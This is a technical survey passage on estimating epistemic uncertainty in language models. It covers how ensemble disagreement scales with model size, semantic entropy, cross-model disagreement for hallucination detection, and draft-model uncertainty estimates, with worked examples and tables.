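The student's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of the student's size. It therefore kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage with an eighth of the weights.

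Much of this improvement did not require an ensemble. When a single model with a loss of 3.71 generated the text, a student of the same size reached 3.43, two thirds of the way from 3.57 to 3.36. Including real text in the mixture was essential, since with equal amounts of training, a student of the single model had a loss of 3.44 with real text and 4.07 without it. Allen-Zhu and Li interpret learning from a single teacher as a hidden form of ensembling, because the student combines the teacher's features with those it finds from its own random start.

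Distillation keeps much of the accuracy of the pooled prediction but discards the disagreement between members, as it does with ordinary students in translation. The student's entropy can still show that the next word is uncertain, but not whether the members disagreed about it. Kim and colleagues got better students by generating each passage from one member instead of from the pool, but the passages aren't labeled by member.

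Training several students on the same generated text would not recover the original models' disagreement either, because each student would learn the same average and the students would differ mostly because of their own training. A user who needs the disagreement has to keep the original models or train a student to predict it, as Fathullah and colleagues did for translation.

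## How disagreement between language models changes with their size

In the ensembles that Kim and colleagues trained on 200 million tokens, differences between members accounted for about a fifth of the loss that better models could still remove. The members shared the rest, so their disagreement did not reflect it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how the fraction due to disagreement changes as language models grow. Larger models disagree less, as Kirsch had found for wider image classifiers, but their shared error seems to fall faster. Disagreement would then account for a growing fraction of the loss that better models could remove.

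### Splitting a model's loss

Let $p$ be the true distribution of the next token in some context and $q$ the model's prediction. Expected log loss is the entropy of $p$ plus $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, so averaging over contexts gives

$$L = E + \text{average KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The irreducible loss, $E$, is what even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the reducible loss.

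A model can have reducible loss because it misses information in the context, or because it states the wrong probabilities given the information it does use. To separate the two, take all the contexts in which the model makes the same prediction $q$, and let $c$ be the distribution of the tokens that actually follow. Then

$$\text{average KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \text{average KL}(p\,\|\,c) + \text{average KL}(c\,\|\,q)$$

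The last term is the calibration error, which is zero for a calibrated model. The term before it is the model's epistemic uncertainty, which measures how much information the context contains about the next token beyond what is already in the prediction. A calibrated model's reducible loss therefore equals its epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose two contexts are equally common, and the next word is "yes" with probability 0.9 in one and 0.5 in the other. A model that cannot tell them apart and always predicts 0.7 is calibrated. Its loss is 0.611 nats, while a perfect predictor's loss is 0.509, the average of 0.325 and 0.693. The difference of 0.102 is epistemic uncertainty. If the model always predicted 0.9 instead, its loss would be 0.765, and the increase of 0.154 over the calibrated model's loss would be calibration error.

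Pretrained models seem to nearly meet the calibration condition, since recalibrating them hardly improved their loss. But this test measured the effect of only one correction, and a better one might have helped more.

For an ensemble, the average member's reducible loss splits again:

$$\bar L - E = (\bar L - L_{\text{pool}}) + (L_{\text{pool}} - E)$$

Here $\bar L$ is the members' average loss and $L_{\text{pool}}$ is the loss of their pooled prediction. The first bracket is the spread, which is the visible part of the uncertainty. The second is the invisible part, which comes from information the pool still lacks. If every member predicts 0.7 in both contexts of the example, the spread is zero and all 0.102 of the uncertainty is invisible.

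Ravanbakhsh and colleagues attribute the part that disagreement doesn't reveal mainly to the limited capacity of models of a given size. But it also includes whatever the ensemble's members missed because they trained on the same text or in the same way.

### Why geometric averaging suits this split

Written as a formula, the geometric pool, which is the rescaled geometric mean of the members' probabilities, is

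$$p_{\text{geo}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{m} p_m(y)^{1/M}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y}\prod_{m} p_m(y)^{1/M}$$

Taking the negative logarithm of the first formula shows that the pool's loss is the members' average loss plus $\ln Z$. The spread is therefore

$$\bar L - L_{\text{pool}} = -\ln Z$$

The spread doesn't depend on the true token, so a user can compute it for a question that nobody has answered yet. If two members assign "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, then $Z$ is √(0.9 × 0.3) + √(0.1 × 0.7) = 0.784, and the spread is 0.243 nats.

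*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* gives the general rule behind this choice. For each loss function, the matching pool is the prediction with the lowest average loss against the members' predictions. This is the ordinary mean for squared error and the geometric mean for log loss, so the geometric spread plays the same role for language models as variance does in regression.

A small ensemble underestimates the spread between models because it measures each member's distance from an average that includes that member. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the spread by $M/(M-1)$, where $M$ is the number of members. This doubles the spread of a pair and raises that of a trio by half. The correction is exact for the variance of independent samples but only approximate for log loss.

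### The models and the test text

The main measurements cover these families:

| Family | Weights per member | Members per size | Training text | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14–405 million | 6–10 | The Pile, a mixture of 22 sources | Seed |
| DataDecide C4 | 7 million–1.3 billion | 3 | Cleaned web pages | Seed |
| DataDecide Dolma | 191 million–1.3 billion | 3 | Web pages, books, code and other text | Seed |
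| Delphi | 447 million–9.7 billion | 3 | Web pages, code and mathematics | Seed |
| Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 | 0.5–14.8 billion | 2 | Different for each generation | Generation |
| Character-level models | 0.9–170 million | 2–3 | Educational web pages | Seed |

Other developers had already released all but the last family. *PolyPythias* (2025) supplied most of the Pythia models by adding 45 pretraining runs, bringing five model sizes to ten seeds each. The Delphi models follow an unusually regular pattern. A formula based on the smaller ones predicted the final loss of the largest, which has 25 billion weights, to within 0.2%, according to Marin's description of one model in the series, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*.

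Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained the character-level models themselves. These models predict one byte at a time, which for English text is usually one character. A model with 256 possible outputs instead of tens of thousands can have fewer than a million weights, so training many from scratch is practical.

The test text was 96 passages from August 2026 web pages, chosen so that the public models were unlikely to have trained on them, though the pages could still quote older text. Each model read up to 1,024 tokens per passage, with the first 64 used only as context. All losses are per byte because the model families divide text into tokens differently. For the DataDecide models, a token averages 4.7 bytes, so a loss of 0.51 nats per byte is about 2.4 nats per token.

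### Spread falls with size, but slowly

The table gives some of the measurements. The visible share is the corrected spread divided by the average member's reducible loss, assuming an irreducible loss of 0.334 nats per byte.

| Members | Average member's loss | Pooled loss | Corrected spread | Visible share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataDecide C4, 76 million weights | 0.688 | 0.666 | 0.034 | 9.5 |
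| DataDecide C4, 598 million | 0.547 | 0.531 | 0.024 | 11.4 |
| DataDecide C4, 1.3 billion | 0.510 | 0.496 | 0.021 | 11.8 |
| Delphi, 447 million | 0.665 | 0.644 | 0.031 | 9.3 |
| Delphi, 2.5 billion | 0.520 | 0.506 | 0.021 | 11.1 |
| Delphi, 9.7 billion | 0.446 | 0.435 | 0.016 | 14.4 |

In every family the spread approximately follows a power law in the number of weights, $N$:

$$\text{spread} \propto N^{-\gamma}$$

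The exponent $\gamma$ ranges from about 0.08 for the character-level models to 0.20 for Delphi. Averaging probabilities in the ordinary way, or measuring mutual information instead of spread, gives similar exponents. The invisible part has a larger exponent in every family, so it falls faster.

For DataDecide C4, the exponents are 0.162 for the spread and 0.240 for the invisible part. Suppose 10% of the uncertainty is visible at some size. In a model ten times larger, the visible part falls from 10 to 10 × 10^(−0.162) = 6.9, and the invisible part falls from 90 to 90 × 10^(−0.240) = 51.8. The visible share therefore rises to 6.9/58.7, or 11.7%. At this rate, a model would have to be more than a trillion times larger than the first for half of the uncertainty to be visible.

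Ravanbakhsh and colleagues extrapolate the curves to models with a trillion weights. At that size, an ensemble whose members differ only in seed would still reveal just 17–20% of its members' epistemic uncertainty for the public models and 13% for the character-level ones.

They also tried assuming that the total reducible loss, instead of the invisible part, follows a power law. This fits the measured losses about equally well, but it implies that the visible share would eventually exceed 100%, which is impossible. The data at these model sizes can't determine which form is right, so the extrapolations depend on an assumption that only larger models can test.

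In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement in ensembles of image classifiers usually fell as a power of the number of training examples. They took this as a law for epistemic uncertainty, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that it describes only the part that shows up as disagreement. Rosso and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model, Phi-2, on growing amounts of data. Their estimate of its uncertainty, based on a bell curve around one set of adapter weights, stayed flat. They suggest that the fine-tuning data were too few to matter after such extensive pretraining.

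### The unknown irreducible loss

The spread can be measured directly, but the visible share also depends on $E$, which nobody knows. Any loss that a model has achieved is an upper limit on $E$. The lowest loss on the August 2026 text was 0.334, by DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. Fitting the loss curves of five families together gave a best estimate of 0.317 for $E$ and, with the upper limit applied, a range of 0.260 to 0.334.

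The next table recalculates the visible share for two sizes of DataDecide C4 under four assumptions about $E$.

| Assumed irreducible loss | Visible share, 76 million weights (%) | Visible share, 1.3 billion weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.334 | 9.5 | 11.8 |
| 0.317 | 9.1 | 10.8 |
| 0.260 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| 0.150 | 6.3 | 5.8 |

When $E$ is lower, the models share more of their error, and the visible share is smaller and grows more slowly with size. At $E = 0.150$ the visible share falls with size. The change from rising to falling happens at 0.20 for DataDecide C4 and Delphi, and at 0.14 for the Qwen pairs. These values are below the fitted range, but that range assumes that each family's loss continues along a smooth curve.

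New training methods could show that the true value of $E$ is lower. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined losses that OpenAI had published for its base models on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. These figures are for code, so they don't give a value of $E$ for web pages, but they show how quickly the best achieved loss can change. Every new record on web text would lower the upper limit on $E$.

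The claim that the visible share rises depends on $E$, so it is less certain than the finding that spread falls slowly with size, which does not depend on $E$.

### Pairs of models from different generations

The Qwen results have another weakness. Each ensemble pairs a Qwen2.5 model with a Qwen3 model of similar size, and the two differ in training data and procedure as well as in seed. Doubling a pair's spread assumes that both models are random draws from one population, but there is no obvious population of which both are typical. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore call the corrected figure descriptive.

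At a trillion weights, the projected visible share is 33% for the Qwen pairs, well above the share for families in which only the seed varies. The difference in training may explain this, because models trained on different text may lack different facts. But the Qwen figure ranges widely, from 17% to 42%, even when only the irreducible loss varies.

A large spread also doesn't guarantee a useful pool when one member is better than the other, because the spread measures the pool's improvement over the average member, and the pool can still be worse than the better one. The same problem affects other comparisons in the study, such as those that pair ordinary models with mixture-of-experts models. The members of the largest pair, DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 with 671 billion weights each, are instead too similar, because they share their early training.

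### Which tokens the members disagree about

A falling average could hide different trends for easy and difficult tokens. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues sorted the test tokens into six groups by difficulty, using the entropy of a separate model, OLMo-7B, and measured the spread in each group across the Pythia model sizes. Spread fell quickly on the easiest tokens and slowly on the hardest, so the hardest tokens accounted for a growing share of the total spread. This may explain why the overall decline is so slow, although nobody has yet derived the power law from it.

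More training and more preceding text lowered the spread between models only at first. In the character-level models, the spread hardly changed once a model had read 25 bytes per weight. In the Qwen pairs, it depended only weakly on preceding text beyond about 16 tokens, even when the models could read 32,768 tokens.

The type of text mattered more. The members disagreed more on folk tunes in musical notation, written descriptions of molecules, records of chess games and formal mathematical proofs than on web text, sometimes several times as much. On these texts too, disagreement fell roughly as a power of model size. Disagreement therefore gave some warning of unusual text, but how much disagreement counts as unusual depends on the size of the models.

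Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether spread also identifies the particular contexts in which a model is wrong. They treated a stronger model's predictions as the truth and measured the members' average divergence from them in 1,280 contexts for each public family. The table shows how much of the variation in this divergence each score accounted for at the largest size tested. A value of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

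| Family | Entropy of one model | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 405 million weights | 0.265 | 0.351 |
| DataDecide C4, 598 million | 0.127 | 0.273 |
| Qwen pair, 14 billion | 0.096 | 0.536 |
| Delphi, 9.7 billion | 0.116 | 0.347 |

Spread was a better score than entropy in all four families. In the image classifiers of Abe and colleagues, by contrast, disagreement added almost nothing to the members' own uncertainty. Text often has many acceptable next words, which raises entropy even when the model has nothing left to learn about the context. But in the character-level models, entropy was better at every size.

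The stronger model is an imperfect stand-in for the truth. The test doesn't count errors that the stronger model shares with the members, so it also misses some of the invisible part. For the Qwen pairs, the stronger model was Qwen2.5-72B, which is closely related to one of the two members. If the Qwen2.5 member is closer to it only because they are related, any difference between the members will look like error in the Qwen3 member, and the 0.536 figure may be too high.

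### Members that share their early training

Training a language model twice doubles the computation, so it is tempting to train once for a while and then split the run into several members. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much spread this loses, using the character-level models:

1. Train a parent model on $b$ bytes of text per weight.
2. Make a copy, including the internal state of the training algorithm.
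3. Continue training both on the same remaining text, in different orders, up to a total of $T = 200$ bytes per weight.
4. Compare the spread between them with the spread between two models trained separately from the start.

They split the runs after 1, 5, 25 and 125 bytes per weight. The share of the spread lost was about

$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

which is close to a square-root law. For a pair, sharing a fraction $b/T$ of the training saves half that fraction of the total work:

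| Shared part of training | Spread lost (%) | Training saved for a pair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31 | 5 |
| 25% | 46 | 12.5 |
| 50% | 63 | 25 |
| 90% | 82 | 45 |

Sharing the first tenth of training removes almost a third of the spread but reduces the work by only a twentieth. The last row is an extrapolation, because the latest split was at 62.5% of training. The formula must also fail near the end of training, because it gives an 86% loss of spread when the members share all their training. They would then be identical, so the loss should be 100%.

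The final weights show a pattern similar to the one Fort and colleagues found in image classifiers. The correlation between the two models' weights was 0.37 to 0.58 after the earliest split, depending on size, and 0.94 to 0.97 after the latest. For separately trained models, different initial weights produced nearly all the spread, and changing the order of the data as well added only about 4%.

These results come from one parent and one separately trained comparison at each size. After the latest split, the largest models kept 38% of the spread of separately trained models, while much smaller ones kept 25%. Late splitting may therefore reduce the spread less in models with more than 170 million weights, the largest size tested.

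### Adapters and a reward for disagreement

Adapters differ from each other even less than late copies do. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze the parent models after 125 bytes per weight, then trained two adapters on each with the remaining text. Pairs of adapters had between a quarter and half the spread of pairs in which all the weights continued to change, and 9–18% of the spread of separately trained models.

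A higher rank lowered each adapter's loss but did not consistently restore the spread. Even at the highest rank, half the width of the model, the pair had less than half the spread of fully trained copies. The pooled adapters also had a higher loss than a single model that had continued training all its weights. The training settings may explain some of the difference, because the adapters used a different training algorithm and learning rate.

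Mühlematter and colleagues found that adapters disagreed more than fully fine-tuned image classifiers. The two results are compatible because their fully fine-tuned classifiers, like their adapters, all started from one pretrained network, so they did not compare adapters with separately pretrained networks. Their adapters also learned a new task, whereas the adapters in the other study continued training on the original one.

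If shared training removes disagreement, one might try to put it back by rewarding the members for differing. In this experiment the parent trained normally after the split, while the copy minimised

$$\text{its own loss} - 2\lambda \times \text{spread between copy and parent}$$

At $\lambda = 1$ this is equivalent to training the copy to minimise the loss of the geometric pool. The table gives results in bits per byte for a model with 2.8 million weights. The spread is uncorrected, so it equals the difference between the two losses.

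| Pair | Average member's loss | Spread | Pooled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late split, no reward | 1.5421 | 0.0075 | 1.5346 |
| Late split with reward, λ = 1 | 1.5544 | 0.0204 | 1.5340 |
| Separate training | 1.5421 | 0.0303 | 1.5118 |

Across four model sizes, the reward increased the spread by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, but the increase in the members' own loss cancelled 93–106% of the resulting gain. With ordinary averaging of probabilities, the pooled loss got worse at every size. Most of the extra disagreement therefore came from new errors in the copy rather than from uncovering errors the two models had shared. Separate training produced more spread without making the members worse.

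### More members or one larger model

Because spread falls more slowly than loss, the power laws imply that an ensemble eventually beats a larger single model with the same total number of weights. Suppose $M$ members have $N$ weights each, and a single model with $MN$ weights trains on the same text. If the part of the loss that depends on size is $aN^{-\alpha}$, the single model improves on one member by

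$$a\,(1-M^{-\alpha})\,N^{-\alpha}$$

If the corrected spread is $cN^{-\gamma}$, pooling improves on the average member by

$$\Bigl(1-\frac{1}{M}\Bigr)\,c\,N^{-\gamma}$$

When $\alpha$ is larger than $\gamma$, the first expression shrinks faster. The ensemble therefore has the lower loss once

$$N > \left[\frac{a\,(1-M^{-\alpha})}{c\,(1-1/M)}\right]^{1/(\alpha-\gamma)}$$

The same reasoning applies to three members against two, or to any larger ensemble against a smaller one, always at a larger size.

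A stricter comparison fixes only the total training compute. The single model can then have $\sqrt{M}$ times as many weights as one member and train on $\sqrt{M}$ times as much text, which for a pair means 41% more of each. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prove that a crossover still exists if model size and data are optimally balanced, but that it comes later because the single model also benefits from the extra text.

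The formula is a poor guide to the actual size of the crossover. For DataDecide C4, $\alpha$ is about 0.253 and $\gamma$ 0.162, so the outer exponent is 11, and an error of 10% in $a/c$ changes the answer almost threefold. Uncertainty about the irreducible loss alone gives these ranges:

| Comparison | Weights per member at the crossover |
|---|---|
| Pythia, two members against one model, same text | 2.9 trillion to 1,600 trillion |
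| DataDecide C4, two members against one model, same training compute | 20 billion to 750 billion |
| DataDecide C4, three members against two, same training compute | 1.3 trillion to 620 trillion |

The second range is lower than the first, although the theory predicts a later crossover at equal compute. But the model families differ, and the DataDecide models did not have the balance of model size and training text that the theorem assumes.

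In the measurements on web text, most ensembles still had a higher loss than a single model with the same budget, although the gap generally narrowed as the models grew. One pair of DataDecide C4 models, with 371 million weights each, had a pooled loss of 0.5594, compared with 0.5650 for a single model with 759 million weights and the same amount of text. The pair tied with a 598-million-weight model that used the same total compute on more text. None of these models had completed its planned training schedule, so finished models might rank differently.

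Ensembles did better on the music, chess, chemistry and proof texts, where many beat single models on either budget. Their members disagree more on these texts, so averaging has more to correct.

Abe and colleagues concluded that a larger network can replace an ensemble. These comparisons support that conclusion for most existing language models of these sizes, but not for all. Kim and colleagues' ensembles overtook single models much earlier because their text was scarce and a single model could not make full use of more weights. For that setting, Yang and colleagues calculate how best to use extra compute when the text and the size of each member are fixed. In their random-feature models, the number of members should grow at least as fast as each member's training time.

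### Next tokens and finished answers

All these measurements are of base models, which have finished pretraining but have not yet been trained as assistants. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not reflect the later reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful. That training could change how much models disagree and how well calibrated they are. The identity between reducible loss and epistemic uncertainty requires calibration, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested it only before reinforcement learning.

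The spread on tokens also includes differences in wording that don't change the meaning, and averaging it over an answer can hide an important disagreement. Suppose one member gives "sofa" a probability of 0.9 and "couch" 0.1, while another does the reverse. The geometric spread is 0.511 nats, although both members mean the same thing. If two members instead agree on every token of a 20-token answer except the year, where they split between two dates in the same proportions, the average spread is only 0.026 nats per token, even though the answer depends entirely on that year. For these reasons, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) compare the meanings of whole answers.

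## Disagreement between the written answers of different language models

Leading language models still often give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. To measure this, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, assembled 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Their hallucination rate is the share of plainly wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, including refusals and partial answers. On a newer version without the questions that had become too easy, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Google's models have much lower rates. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so it was wrong on only about 5% of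 them.

A highly accurate model may still guess when it can't answer correctly. In the results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It was therefore wrong on about 12% of the questions, more than half of those it didn't answer correctly. A fluent guess looks just like a correct answer, so the user needs some other sign that the answer may be wrong.

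Disagreement between models could be a sign of uncertainty, but it has to be disagreement about meaning. For translations, Malinin and Gales estimated mutual information over whole sequences, which counts different wordings as separate outputs even when they mean the same thing.

### Grouping one model's answers by meaning

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed a way to do this with a single model in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested it widely. Semantic entropy takes three steps:

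1. Sample ten answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A language model or a smaller program trained for the purpose makes this judgment.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups, $-\sum_g f_g \ln f_g$, where $f_g$ is the share of the answers in group $g$.

The standard version weights the answers by the model's probabilities, but simple counts work about as well and need only the text. One example is the question of which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The right answer is KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes answers KRAS G12D. The table shows three possible sets of ten answers, all worded differently.

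| Meanings of the ten answers | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten say G12C | 2.303 | 0 |
| Six say G12C, three G12D, one another protein | 2.303 | 0.898 |
| Ten say G12D | 2.303 | 0 |

Entropy over wordings is the same in every row. Semantic entropy differs between the first two rows, but it is the same for the first row and the third, where every answer is wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models and five sets of questions. A wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one 79.0% of the time, averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set. The figure was 69.1% for entropy over wordings and 69.8% for asking the model whether its own answer was true. For a long text, such as a biography, their program splits it into single claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and samples new answers to those questions.

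The grouping can make a model look uncertain even when its answers are compatible. In one case, some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 and others only as 1998. The program put them in separate groups because the year does not imply the day.

The third row of the table shows a more serious problem. Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. They state that their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because its training data contained a common misconception. Drawing more samples from such a model repeats the error.

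### Comparing a model with models from other companies

A second model may not repeat the first one's error. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore compare a model's answers with one another and with those of other companies' models. Let $r$ and $r'$ be two answers from the model under test, $q_i$ an answer from model $i$ in a group of $m$ models, and $s$ a score for how similar two answers are in meaning. Their measure of epistemic uncertainty is

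$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[s(r,r')\bigr] - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}\bigl[s(r,q_i)\bigr]$$

The first term is the similarity within the model and the second is the similarity across models. Suppose $s$ is 1 when two answers have the same meaning and 0 otherwise, and the group has five models, including the one under test. If that model and one other always answer G12D and the remaining three always answer G12C, the similarity is 1 within the model and 2/5 across the group. The gap is 0.6, although the tested model's semantic entropy would be zero.

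Hamidieh and colleagues treat the variation within the model, $1-\mathbb{E}[s(r,r')]$, as aleatoric uncertainty and add it to the gap between the similarity within the model and the similarity across models. The similarity within the model cancels out, leaving one minus the similarity across models. This total measures how much a model's answers differ from the group's, whether or not its own answers agree with each other.

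The labels are only approximate. The question about sotorasib has one right answer, so if a model's answers to it vary, the cause is missing knowledge rather than chance in the world. The gap can also be negative. If the model answers G12C 60% of the time and G12D otherwise, while the other four always answer G12C, its answers are more similar to theirs (0.60) than to one another (0.52).

### Gains over repeated sampling

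The experiments used five models with 7 to 9 billion weights each, all trained to follow instructions: Google's Gemma 2, IBM's Granite 3.0, Meta's Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The ten tasks were seven sets of questions, school arithmetic, translation from German and news summarisation. Each test used 100 prompts, and a larger Llama model judged whether the answers were correct.

Both approaches used ten answers per prompt. Self-consistency, the usual approach, took all ten from the model under test and measured how much they varied. The sum used two from each of the five models. The table gives the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one, averaged over the five models. The translation figures are averages of the paper's scores for each model, because its summary table conflicts with those scores.

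| Task | Self-consistency | Gap alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA (partly ambiguous questions) | 0.716 | 0.520 | 0.753 |
| CoQA (conversations about a passage) | 0.659 | 0.774 | 0.800 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.617 | 0.529 | 0.651 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.582 | 0.654 | 0.733 |
| NQ-open (questions from web searches) | 0.676 | 0.533 | 0.727 |
| QASPER (questions about scientific papers) | 0.610 | 0.531 | 0.642 |
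| TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.600 | 0.817 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.533 | 0.541 | 0.557 |
| Translation from German | 0.742 | 0.704 | 0.867 |
| XSum (news summaries) | 0.603 | 0.527 | 0.707 |

The sum did best on every task, although the gap alone did worse than self-consistency on seven of them. With only 100 prompts per task, the smallest differences could be due to chance. The gap was most useful for detecting confident errors. Among the 5% of answers with the least variation within a model, the gap was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

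Drawing more samples from one model did not work as well as using several models. In a separate test on TriviaQA, increasing the number of samples from five to 20 raised self-consistency's score for Gemma only from 0.70 to 0.71, while one answer from each of the five models scored 0.84. Most of the improvement from adding models came with the second and third. Adding copies of a single model with random noise in their weights helped less than adding models from other companies.

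The effect on accuracy was modest when a program declined to answer the most uncertain fifth of the questions. On HotpotQA, accuracy on the rest was 69.2% with the sum and 66.2% with self-consistency. On TruthfulQA, it was 73.0% with the sum and 75.0% with self-consistency. Loading five models also takes time. On one graphics processor, a job that took a single model 244 seconds took the five models 392 seconds, although five processors working in parallel finished it in about 78.

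The similarity score is another weakness. Hamidieh and colleagues turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured the angle between the lists. Two sentences may get very similar lists if they differ only in that one says "G12C" and the other "G12D". On TriviaQA, using a program that judges whether one answer implies the other instead improved the sum's score for all five models, for example from 0.815 to 0.885 for Mistral.

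There is less evidence on larger models. On TriviaQA, both scores tended to fall as the model under test grew, though the sum still scored higher even when the 7-to-9-billion-weight models checked a Qwen model with 32 billion. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the sum raised the score from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58, still close to chance, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are much older than those in the guessing figures above.

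### Differences in skill and shared mistakes

This method is very different from the 2017 recipe, in which the members differ only in their random seeds. Hamidieh and colleagues use models that differ in maker, design, training data and skill. They take the answer from one model and use the others' answers only for comparison, without averaging them.

Comparing models trained on different data should reveal some errors that members of one model family share. But differences in skill also cause disagreement. If one model is right and the other four always give the same wrong answer, the right model has a gap of 0.8. Llama was the most accurate model on the arithmetic problems, with 69% right, while Mistral got 35%. Adding the gap lowered Llama's detection score on these problems from 0.727 to 0.626. Hamidieh and colleagues note that equal weights suit only models of similar quality.

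The method also relies on different models giving different wrong answers. If four of the five models repeat the same wrong answer, each of the four has a gap of 0.2, the same as if they were right and the fifth were wrong. If all five repeat it, the gap is zero. Models from different companies may well share mistakes, because they learn from much of the same web text.

Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge this danger, but they measured how often the models got the same questions right. The gap worked better on tasks where this overlap was larger, with a correlation of 0.72 across tasks. They explain that the models tend to agree on questions they can answer and to give different answers to questions they can't. The overlap in right answers does not measure how often two models give the same wrong one.

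TruthfulQA's questions target misconceptions that many people repeat online. The gap scored only 0.541 there, little better than chance, as one would expect if the models had learned the same misconceptions. This evidence is indirect, and Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the low score to the questions allowing many different valid answers. Both explanations may be true.

### Small draft models in place of large ones

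*Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (Park, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) uses small draft models to avoid running several full-sized models for every answer. Some systems already use a draft model to generate text faster. The draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The paper's method compares probabilities for single tokens, so it does not deal with differences in wording.

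Let $q_k$ be draft $k$'s prediction for the next token, $\bar q$ the average over $K$ drafts, and $p$ the large model's prediction, averaged over plausible versions of its weights. Park and colleagues estimate epistemic uncertainty as the drafts' average divergence from $p$, which splits into two terms:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \text{KL}(q_k\,\|\,p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \text{KL}(q_k\,\|\,\bar q) + \text{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,p)$$

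The first term on the right is the disagreement among the drafts, and the second is the distance between their average and the large model. If two drafts give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and the large model gives 0.6, the terms are 0.032 and 0.092, which add to 0.124. If both drafts gave 0.8, the first term would be zero but the second would still be 0.092. So the second term also includes cases where the drafts are simply worse than the large model.

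The large model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and the drafts were Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion. Training worked as follows:

1. The large model wrote four answers to each training problem in GSM8K.
2. Park and colleagues split these answers into separate parts, one for each of six drafts.
3. At every training step they added random noise to the large model's weights, and the draft learned to match the altered model's predictions.
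4. Another model learned from all the answers in the same way, to approximate the average prediction $p$.

Splitting the data goes against the 2017 advice to train every member on all of it, but these drafts start from the same pretrained weights, so they lack independent random starts to make them differ. Splitting reduced the typical error in the uncertainty estimate from 0.327 with untrained drafts to 0.204. Training every draft on the full data from slightly altered starting weights reduced it only to 0.317. Combining the split with altered starting weights gave 0.314, so splitting did not always help much.

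The "true" uncertainty in this test was the disagreement among three noisy copies of the same 8-billion-weight model, so the drafts learned to predict how sensitive one model is to noise. If all three copies made the same error, it would not show up in their disagreement or in the disagreement among well-trained drafts.

The hallucination detection task was to spot wrong solutions to GSM8K problems. The comparison method, TokUR, repeatedly runs the large model with small random changes to its weights. The first column gives the chance that a wrong solution scores higher than a right one.

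| Method | Detection | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| TokUR | 0.7823 | 0.0652 |
| Untrained 3-billion-weight drafts | 0.7853 | 0.0760 |
| Trained 3-billion-weight drafts | 0.7839 | 0.0576 |

All three methods detected errors about equally well, and the drafts did so without the special training, which improved only the calibration of the probabilities. The drafts also save less computation than one table in the paper indicates. That table lists the computation for the 3-billion-weight drafts as 0.75 times TokUR's, but another lists it as 1.08 times. The second figure matches the sizes of the models, since six drafts and one large model use 26 billion weights per token, and three runs of the large model use 24 billion. Drafts with 1 billion weights need 0.58 times the computation and scored 0.7781.

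### Questions with several right answers

Most of these tests use questions with one right answer. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Certainty* that the methods succeed because of this and fail on questions with several right answers.

They took 468 questions from a dataset called MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA, and estimated how probable each right answer should be by counting how often the fact appears in Wikipedia. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, so each answer should have a probability of about a third. The true epistemic uncertainty is the divergence $\text{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)$ between these probabilities, $p^*$, and the model's, $p$, after grouping answers by meaning.

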